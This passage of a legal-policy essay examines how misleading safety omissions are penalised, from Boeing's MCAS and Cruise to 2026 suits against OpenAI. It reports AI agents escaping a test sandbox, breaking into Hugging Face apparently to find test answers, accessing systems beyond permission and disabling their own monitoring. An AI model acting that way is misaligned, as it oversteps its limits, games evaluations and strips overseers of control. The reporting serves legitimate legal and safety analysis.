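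Boeing admitted the following events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in January 2021. In June 2015 its staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp high-speed turn, which airline pilots wouldn't normally make. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group, but not the training group, about this change.

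On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot of the 737 MAX noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. That was fair about the 2015 briefing, but the two men then did not correct the training group's mistaken understanding. Within days the chief pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's draft training report, saying it operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January 2017. Neither the report the FAA published that July nor the manuals US airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS.

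Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after that crash. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions", and agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing committed $2.51 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines whose planes were grounded, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. The fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, and was the lowest in the sentencing guidelines' range. A fine equal to the gain deters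 only a company that expects to be caught every time. Boeing's losses from the grounding were far larger than the fine and presumably worried it more.

Prosecutors also indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him of every charge in March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. He was the only individual to face criminal charges over the crashes. Boeing had accepted that its pilots intended to deceive the FAA to settle its own case, but proving Forkner's intent to a jury was harder.

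### How the criminal case ended

The 2021 agreement didn't require an outside monitor, partly because prosecutors thought the misconduct was confined to a few employees. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the U.S. Department of Justice's running record of the case, shows that the department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud. It also shows that Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July and that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

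In May 2025 the Justice Department offered not to prosecute Boeing if the company paid or invested over $1.1 billion, including an additional $445 million for the crash victims' families (Fortune (2025)). The deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November, writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" but that he had no authority to block it (Insurance Journal (2026)).

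The families could do little about this. In 2020 the department wrongly told a representative of some of them that Boeing wasn't under criminal investigation, and later blamed an internal miscommunication. A judge held in 2023 that the department had broken the law by not consulting the families before the first agreement. When they challenged the dismissal, the Fifth Circuit held that victims have a right to confer with prosecutors but can't have an appeals court review the merits of a decision to drop a case. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, nearly ten years after the chat about the simulator, and Boeing has not been convicted for what it left out.

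The SEC (2022) found that Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had misled investors after the first 737 MAX crash. In a press release that Muilenburg edited and approved, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The release didn't mention that an internal review had found MCAS, a flight-control function, to be an "airplane safety issue", or that Boeing was already redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting the findings.

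Two features of the SEC's case against Boeing would help the agency against an AI developer. First, the SEC relied on negligence, which is enough under some antifraud provisions that only the government can enforce, so it didn't need evidence like the pilots' chat. Second, it treated a very general boast as misleading because Boeing knew of a specific fact that undercut it. A court might have called the boast puffery, but Boeing settled, so no judge had to decide.

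Investors suing Boeing are still fighting over procedure. In July 2026, an appeals court overturned a ruling that had let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over.

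Cruise staff met regulators the next day with a video of the crash. According to lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash.

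Cruise's written reports were easier to judge, because they described the collision and left out the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a business that had cost General Motors (GM) billions, while the suspension took Cruise's cars off California's roads. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

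Investors did better than they usually do in *Shamoon v. GM*, where a March 2025 ruling let their suit proceed. Pao and colleagues explain that the judge treated Cruise's two marketing terms differently because of how investors would read them. She thought a reasonable investor would take "fully driverless" to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel, which was true. "Level 4" comes from an engineering standard published by SAE, a professional society, and covers cars that can drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. Investors could sue over that phrase because the court could measure it against the standard.

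### When "may" meant "has"

The SEC sued Facebook in July 2019 over hypothetical warnings like those the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over four years later. Facebook had learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, but for more than two years its filings warned only that people's data might be misused. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, took the story to newspapers in March 2018. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million, about 16 hours of its 2018 revenue, without admitting the allegations.

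On the same day, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, partly for breaking an earlier privacy order. The two penalties covered overlapping events, but the FTC's was 50 times larger and came from a specific commitment Facebook had already made to a regulator.

In 2020 Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed it. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies that had played down what the hackers did to them:

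- Unisys described its risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which the hackers had taken gigabytes of data. It paid $4 million.
- Avaya reported access to a limited number of emails and left out at least 145 shared files. It paid $1 million.
- Check Point knew of the intrusion but described its risks in generic terms. It paid $995,000.
- Mimecast disclosed the attack but not what kind of code the hackers had stolen or how many encrypted credentials they had reached. It paid $990,000.

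Two of the five SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused their colleagues of second-guessing the victims of a crime and argued that the missing details weren't material.

The SEC had sued SolarWinds itself a year earlier. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of that case, including the claims about SolarWinds' risk factors and its first report of the attack. He found that the company had warned of cyberattacks in enough detail and treated its blog posts and podcasts as puffery. But he kept the claim about a "Security Statement" on its website, which described strong access controls and password rules while employees' messages described serious failings. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but the judge reasoned that investors could read it too. A shareholder suing over a system card would have to make the same argument.

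No court will test that claim further, because the SEC dropped the suit in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. The SEC said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case. The agency had changed chairman between the four settlements and the dismissal, but the rule against half-truths had not changed.

### A deadline that most sponsors missed

The New York settlement had made one company publish its trial results. In September 2007, four months after Nissen's paper, Congress required sponsors of most drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. Sponsors that didn't could be fined up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. At the original maximum, a sponsor that ignored the FDA for a year would owe over $3.6 million for one trial.

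In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at Oxford checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. As of 2025 the FDA had sent a handful of formal notices of non-compliance and had not fined anyone. Daily fines can begin only 30 days after a notice, so a sponsor that waits for the notice and posts its results within those 30 days pays nothing for years of delay.

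Most sponsors that received a warning letter from the FDA seem to have complied, which suggests the agency could have raised compliance just by sending more letters. In Europe, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had reported results for about half of the trials whose results were due. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, while other sponsors, mostly universities, had reported 11%. Reporting by British universities improved sharply after a parliamentary committee said it might question the worst performers in public.

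The FDA was similarly slow to act on misleading drug advertisements until its burst of letters in 2025.

Private suits fill only part of the gap. NERA, an economics consultancy, found that courts grant around three in five of the motions to dismiss they decide in securities class actions. Over the longer run, about half of all such suits settle, more than 40% end in dismissal and fewer than 1% reach a verdict. A developer's lawyers can therefore reasonably expect to get rid of a typical suit before having to hand over any test records. Many of the dismissed suits were probably weak, so these rates don't show that guilty companies escape.

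### What set off enforcement

| Case | Visible harm came first | A whistleblower exposed it | Two records disagreed | Omission to first penalty | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avandia | Only in pooled trial data | No | Yes | 11 years | $242.6 million fine; $657 million civil settlement |
| Boeing | 346 deaths | No | Yes | 4 years | $2.5 billion in 2021; $201 million to the SEC; $1.1 billion in 2025 |
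| Cruise | One serious injury | No | Yes | Under a year | About $2.1 million; suspended permits |
| Facebook | Misused data | Yes | Yes | 3½ years | $100 million to the SEC |
| Four SolarWinds customers | A major hack | No | Yes | About 3 years | $7 million in total |
| SolarWinds | The same hack | No | Yes | None | None |
| Unposted trial results | No | No | Yes | None | None as of 2025 |

Every row has conflicting records, including the two without a penalty, so they can't be what makes agencies act. Anyone can compare the trial register with the legal deadline for free, as the Oxford group did for thousands of trials. Still, a second record probably lets an agency win once it has decided to act. Without the chat, Boeing could have said that its pilots never knew about the change to MCAS, and without the video, Cruise could have disputed what its car did.

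Visible harm better distinguishes the companies that were penalised from those that were not. Every company that paid a penalty had first been linked to publicly visible harm, although in Avandia's case the harm was at first detectable only through statistical analysis. The one omission that harmed nobody in particular drew no penalty. The SolarWinds suit shows that visible harm doesn't guarantee a penalty, especially when an agency's leadership changes before the case ends.

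Whistleblowers mattered less in these cases than their reputation suggests. Wylie is the only one in the table who exposed the omission, and he worked for Cambridge Analytica, not Facebook. Employees at Cruise and Boeing knew the omitted facts, but regulators learned of Cruise's from a video and Boeing's from a crash.

These seven cases were chosen for their fame, so they can't show how often misleading omissions are punished. The table also excludes any omission that nobody discovered. Discovery usually requires a second record, which is why the fourth column has an entry for every case. The penalties follow the harm more closely than the behaviour. Boeing and Cruise each left one fact out of what they told a federal safety agency, and Boeing paid more than a thousand times as much.

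Judging by this record, the three gaps in the system card are unlikely to be punished. Nobody has suffered a visible injury from the skipped cyber tests, the signs that the model recognized it was being tested, or the biology result. The test plan, the transcripts and the biology data are all on the developer's own servers. The biology result is the most likely of the three to reach an official, if the developer has to include it in a confidential summary of risks from internal use, but someone at the state office would still have to compare that summary with the published card.

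## Enforcement against AI developers so far

US agencies that have penalised companies over AI have usually done so for overselling it. Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that had advertised uses of AI they couldn't back up, paid a combined $400,000 to settle with the SEC in March 2024. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, paid the FTC $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the software worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53%.

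These cases concern what a product can do, so an agency can often check the claim by testing the product. Frontier developers' safety claims mostly concern what a model won't do, or how carefully the company handles it, and the company holds the evidence. The FTC came closest to challenging such a claim in November 2024, when it accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its scanners found weapons in schools. Evolv settled and let some schools cancel their contracts. The agency has since become less keen on AI cases. In December 2025 it withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, saying that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The accusations about frontier safety have come from watchdogs, states and advocacy groups.

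### The first accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which serves as its frontier AI framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop high-risk models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

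OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

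SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and forbids it to mislead anyone about whether it does. The charge that OpenAI misled people looks weak, because it published its interpretation in the system card, where the Midas Project could read it and object. The charge that OpenAI broke its framework is more serious, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, and a company that sincerely misreads its own rules can still violate them. But a judge would have to decide what the framework meant, and might hesitate to penalise a company over a sentence with two plausible readings.

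The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks so that the results would be accurate. Agents running on the models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They had apparently reasoned that the site might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

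Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. California later alleged that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that it lasted roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI apparently had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this, since the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and no catastrophic harm. The one reporting category that doesn't require such harm covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED takes the exclusion to cover the Hugging Face test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not asked the models to deceive anyone. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have to show deception that revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A mandatory report would also have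 gone to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so it would not have informed the public.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An executive at a company that sells AI control systems pointed out that such rules would cost smaller rivals more than OpenAI, but he thought they might be necessary.

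### What California says OpenAI left out

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, arguing in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI both endangered the public and misled it. The assurances in the table are the state's summaries of what OpenAI said. The allegation about the Preparedness Framework comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

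| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to keep models from breaking out | It has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
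| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and testing models |
| Its Preparedness Framework calls for continuous, robust monitoring | It never put that monitoring in place |

*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes agents escaping containment more than 80 times. The figure comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, but the state's phrase is that OpenAI "lost control" of the agents. That could include anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to a break-in at another company. The state does describe several serious cases, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information and a case in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

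OpenAI had made public only 27 of more than 80 incidents by the time of the suit, according to Beijing Daily's *失控80多次只公开披露27起，OpenAI被加州总检察长告了！* (2026). In September, it published six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Whether leaving out the rest makes OpenAI's disclosures half-truths depends on how it presented the published cases. If it offered them as a full account while knowing of dozens more, it did what the landowner in *Macquarie* did when he mentioned two roads and left out the third. If it offered them as examples, the omission is much easier to defend.

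Dates matter just as much, because an assurance about secure testing that OpenAI gave in 2025 can't be misleading for leaving out an escape in July 2026. The state has to find statements that OpenAI made, or left standing, after it knew of escapes or had good reason to suspect them. The allegation about warning signs in the weeks before the attack is therefore more useful to the state than the total of 80.

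The meaning of "oversight" could also become an issue. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A reader told that a company constantly oversees its tests will probably assume that people are watching. If the monitoring was mostly automated, the claim could be literally true and still mislead, particularly since OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had disabled their own monitoring.

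California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Openly withholding documents from an investigator isn't deception in itself, because it doesn't give anyone a false belief, and the state can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. But the state's deception claim depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and when, so the outcome may depend on the missing documents.

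### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "an extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He didn't address the figure of 80.

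The point about other labs has some merit. Anthropic was the only other frontier developer known in July to have disclosed a containment failure. By November, according to advocacy groups that have sued the industry, several companies were investigating incidents that might number in the thousands. Companies that disclosed nothing may have given the state less to quote. But this is a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of deception. If OpenAI told customers that its sandboxes would hold when it had reason to know they wouldn't, it doesn't matter that a rival's sandboxes also failed. The reports published since July can't correct what people were told before then, although they weaken any claim that the deception is continuing.

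### Deception without intent

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and courts usually ask how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the state doesn't have to prove scienter, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

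Two cases about ordinary goods show that a company must be accurate when it makes a claim about how its product is made, but can often say nothing. Kwikset sold locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or involved foreign labour. In 2011 the California Supreme Court let buyers sue even though the locks worked, because some people care where a product comes from. Mars sold chocolate without mentioning that child labour may have gone into the cocoa. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that Mars had no duty to put this on the wrapper.

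California courts have sometimes required sellers to disclose a fact when they alone know it, when they actively conceal it, or when they have disclosed only part of the truth. The courts are also more willing to require disclosure of a hazard to the buyer than of moral problems in the supply chain. The state's best precedent is probably its suit against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. The company's leaflets and marketing materials described some complications but left out serious long-term ones that it knew about. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million.

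OpenAI can argue that people subscribe to ChatGPT for what it does and don't care how the company runs its laboratory. The Kwikset ruling is a good answer to that, and the FTC treats safety claims as material to consumers. California will find it harder to show that ordinary customers saw the assurances. A sentence in a technical report is less likely to deceive the public than one in an advertisement, so the state will want to show that OpenAI repeated its assurances where customers would see them.

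Under this standard, the made-up system card's sentence about cyber testing is likely to mislead readers who don't know about the skipped tests (fact A). Unlike under securities law, it doesn't matter whether the executive who approved the sentence knew about them. For the same reason, the signs that the model recognised its tests (fact B) support a stronger claim than they do under Rule 10b-5. The biology result (fact C) resembles the cocoa example, because the card made no claim about biology and the danger is to strangers more than to the buyer. The state could still argue that the developer alone knew of a serious hazard, and that the omission was "unlawful" if SB 53 required the card to include the result.

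### Why the suit doesn't lead with SB 53

The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and press accounts describe the same two grounds. SB 53 is not among them. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case, but the suit doesn't depend on it.

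The reporting duty probably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, so a claim that OpenAI broke it would have been weak. SB 53's ban on misleading statements fits better, since OpenAI's assurances were partly about keeping dangerous models under control. The ban also covers a large developer's statements about following its own framework, so California could have used it for the allegation about the Preparedness Framework. But it would cover the other assurances only as statements about catastrophic risk, and the parties could dispute whether an attack on one company qualifies. The ban also has the good-faith exception, and it has applied only since January 2026, while California says that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks and promising safeguards for much longer.

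SB 53 provides for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California is asking the court, under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it counted a million Californians who had each received a misleading assurance, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. In the pelvic mesh case, the courts counted individual pieces of literature, at $1,250 each.

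### The nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right that the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or a clear road. California argues that OpenAI's testing puts anything connected to the internet at risk and makes other people pay to protect themselves. This claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything, because it concerns the danger of the tests.

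Nuisance law is suited to continuing hazards, so OpenAI's improvements since July matter. If the new safeguards work, a court may have little left to abate. California does have a precedent for applying nuisance law to a company's past conduct. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous, and they later settled for $305 million. In that case, though, the hazard was continuing because the paint was still on the walls. OpenAI will argue that its hazard was an experiment that has ended, while the state will point to the other incidents and to the more capable models now in development.

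### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. It named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT's users. Florida alleges that the chatbot has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data, while OpenAI advertised it as safe for teenagers.

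The clearest omission claim concerns ordinary advertising. OpenAI ran campaigns showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and promoted it for managing healthcare. Florida says these advertisements never disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes or invents information. To show that it does, the state cites a study by public broadcasters in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had problems. That figure combines results for several companies' products, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

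OpenAI can point to the notice in the app that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but this may not be a complete defence because users normally see it only after the advertisement has persuaded them. Some of the other statements look like puffery. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is hard to test, although a person who followed bad medical advice from GPT-5 might see it as a specific claim.

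Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. Under its deceptive practices law, the state would have to connect him to the deception itself and couldn't rely on his title alone, so the complaint alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. The Park doctrine in drug law would make liability much easier to prove, since prosecutors need to show only that an executive had the power to prevent a violation. Florida also disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in state court.

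On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without any basis. The states say it created an appearance of safety with an age rating of 12 or 13 for its app and an unkept pledge of computing power for safety research. They also say whistleblowers had warned the company about the dangers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

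A broken pledge is closer to a misstatement than to an omission, and is easier to prove because the promised amount can be compared with the amount spent. The age rating is more like the FTC policy's example of abridged books, because parents who see an app rated for 12-year-olds will assume that someone had a reason to think it suitable for that age. The Hugging Face attack also appears in all eight suits, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is the closest claim in the other states' suits to California's case.

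### The advocacy groups' suit

On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The groups want to halt the companies' development of more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They ask for no money in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. They rely on the same consumer statute as California but make nearly the opposite argument about disclosure, writing that the companies "have been frank" about the danger.

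Most of the groups' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and incidents from this year, including a false tip that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police about a murder. The groups argue that building systems nobody can control is an unfair practice even when a company does it openly, and they make almost no complaint about hidden facts.

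The advocacy groups face two obstacles that the Attorney General doesn't. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice cost them money or property. An advocacy group can meet that test if it spent resources responding to a threat to its existing mission, as the California Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about the insurer Aetna, but money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. The groups must then show that the practice is unfair. Courts disagree about the test, and several versions require weighing the harm against the benefits. In the tractor case, the FTC only had to compare burns with the cost of a warning campaign. A judge here would have to compare a risk that nobody can measure with the value of most of the frontier AI industry, and would probably consider that a job for legislators.

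### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The suits overlap, so it is easier to compare the claims than the plaintiffs.

| Claim | Brought by | What the plaintiff must show | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | California, Florida and the eight other states | Statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Misstatements and half-truths |
| Fraud | Florida | A false or misleading statement, knowledge that it was false, and people who relied on it and lost by it | Misstatements and half-truths |
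| Failure to warn | Florida | A danger OpenAI knew or should have known of, no adequate warning, and harm that a warning would have prevented | Silence about a danger |
| Public nuisance | California and Florida | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Unsafe conduct |
| Unfair practices | The advocacy groups | A practice whose harm outweighs its benefits, or that offends public policy, depending on the court's test | Unsafe conduct |

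No judge appears to have ruled on any of these claims by early December 2026. OpenAI has publicly admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The rest, including what the company knew when it gave its assurances, has only been alleged. OpenAI can first try to end California's case early by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, don't violate the law. A judge would then have to decide whether a company's claims about its internal testing can deceive the people who use its products.

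## Whether liability makes safety disclosures fuller or thinner

The suits against AI developers rely heavily on what the developers published, so a lawyer could reasonably advise other developers to publish less. Critics of liability expect developers to take that advice, while supporters think a well-drafted law can prevent this.

### The advice a lawyer would give

The system card's sentence "Safety testing found no dangerous cyber capability" is legally risky because the developer skipped two of its five tests. The developer could fix the sentence by disclosing the skipped tests. It could also switch to "we evaluated the model in line with our framework", which would give a shareholder little basis for a claim but would also give a hospital no useful information.

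A card that admits the skipped tests no longer misleads investors, but a family suing over a patient's death could use it to show that the developer knew its testing was incomplete. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the same problem with training data, where developers may rationally break a disclosure law that carries small risks if obeying it would expose them to larger claims under copyright or privacy law. SB 53 could create a similar incentive, because its penalties are small compared with what a jury could award.

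Courts and the SEC also give lawyers good reason to recommend vague, boilerplate disclosures. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault risk factors that were longer and more standardised.

### What companies did when the risk of lawsuits changed

Accounting researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly by counting the forecasts that companies give investors. The results point both ways.

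Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies gave early warning of about 25% of their large earnings disappointments, but of fewer than 10% of other results. He thought they were trying to avoid the lawsuits that a sudden fall in the share price attracts. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of being sued, and found that companies issued more forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell.

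Other studies support the critics. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 class actions and found that companies told investors less after being sued. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that after states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, companies there issued more forecasts, filed more voluntary reports and wrote longer discussions of their results.

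Companies that get sued are often already in trouble, which could explain some of what Rogers and Van Buskirk found. Houston's and Bourveau's studies have less of this problem because both compared companies affected by a legal change with companies that weren't. They reached opposite answers, possibly because the suits differed. Fear of a class action over a fall in its share price gives a company a reason to release bad news early, while suits against directors may mostly make directors cautious about what they sign.

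The evidence that liability encourages early disclosure applies poorly to AI. An earnings shortfall becomes public within weeks whatever the company does, so hiding it only adds to the damages, but a worrying biology result may never become public. An AI developer therefore has less reason to disclose early than a company with a bad quarter, and just as much reason to fear that its disclosures will be quoted against it.

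A finding about the 1995 safe harbour for forecasts applies better to AI safety disclosures. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies forecast more often once they had that protection. SB 53's good-faith exception protects honest speakers in a similar way, but not against suits by shareholders or injured families.

Developers were already disclosing less before SB 53 took effect, when they faced little liability for safety statements. The average score on a yearly index of AI developers' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, although the researchers had changed their criteria. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. In 2025, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the largest companies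 try to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to score very high. Copyright suits may explain some of the silence about training data, which the index also covers, but fear of lawsuits can't be the only reason developers withhold information.

### A reporting duty that produced thin reports

Supporters say lawmakers can stop companies from staying silent by listing what they must report. The SEC's 2023 rule on disclosing cyberattacks partly tested this idea. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 reports by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that companies disclosed about 60% more incidents than before, but fewer than one in ten reports described the material impact. Some companies also filed reports under the rule for attacks they hadn't judged material, and in May 2024 SEC official Erik Gerding asked them to report those under a different heading.

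So the rule got companies to report, but their reports gave little detail. The short deadline is partly to blame, since a company may still not know what the hackers took when its report is due. An AI developer has no such excuse for a thin system card, because it finished its tests before writing the card. The rule also requires companies to describe the impact in their own words, which leaves room for vagueness.

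Long lists can also lead readers to overlook warnings. Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan (2011) counted an average of about 70 side effects on American drug labels, and 525 on the longest. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its safety alerts, some of them rightly. This research applies well to notices inside a chatbot, where every extra message competes for a user's attention. It applies much less to system cards, because specialists search those for particular results, and extra rows in a table of tests don't make that harder.

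### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

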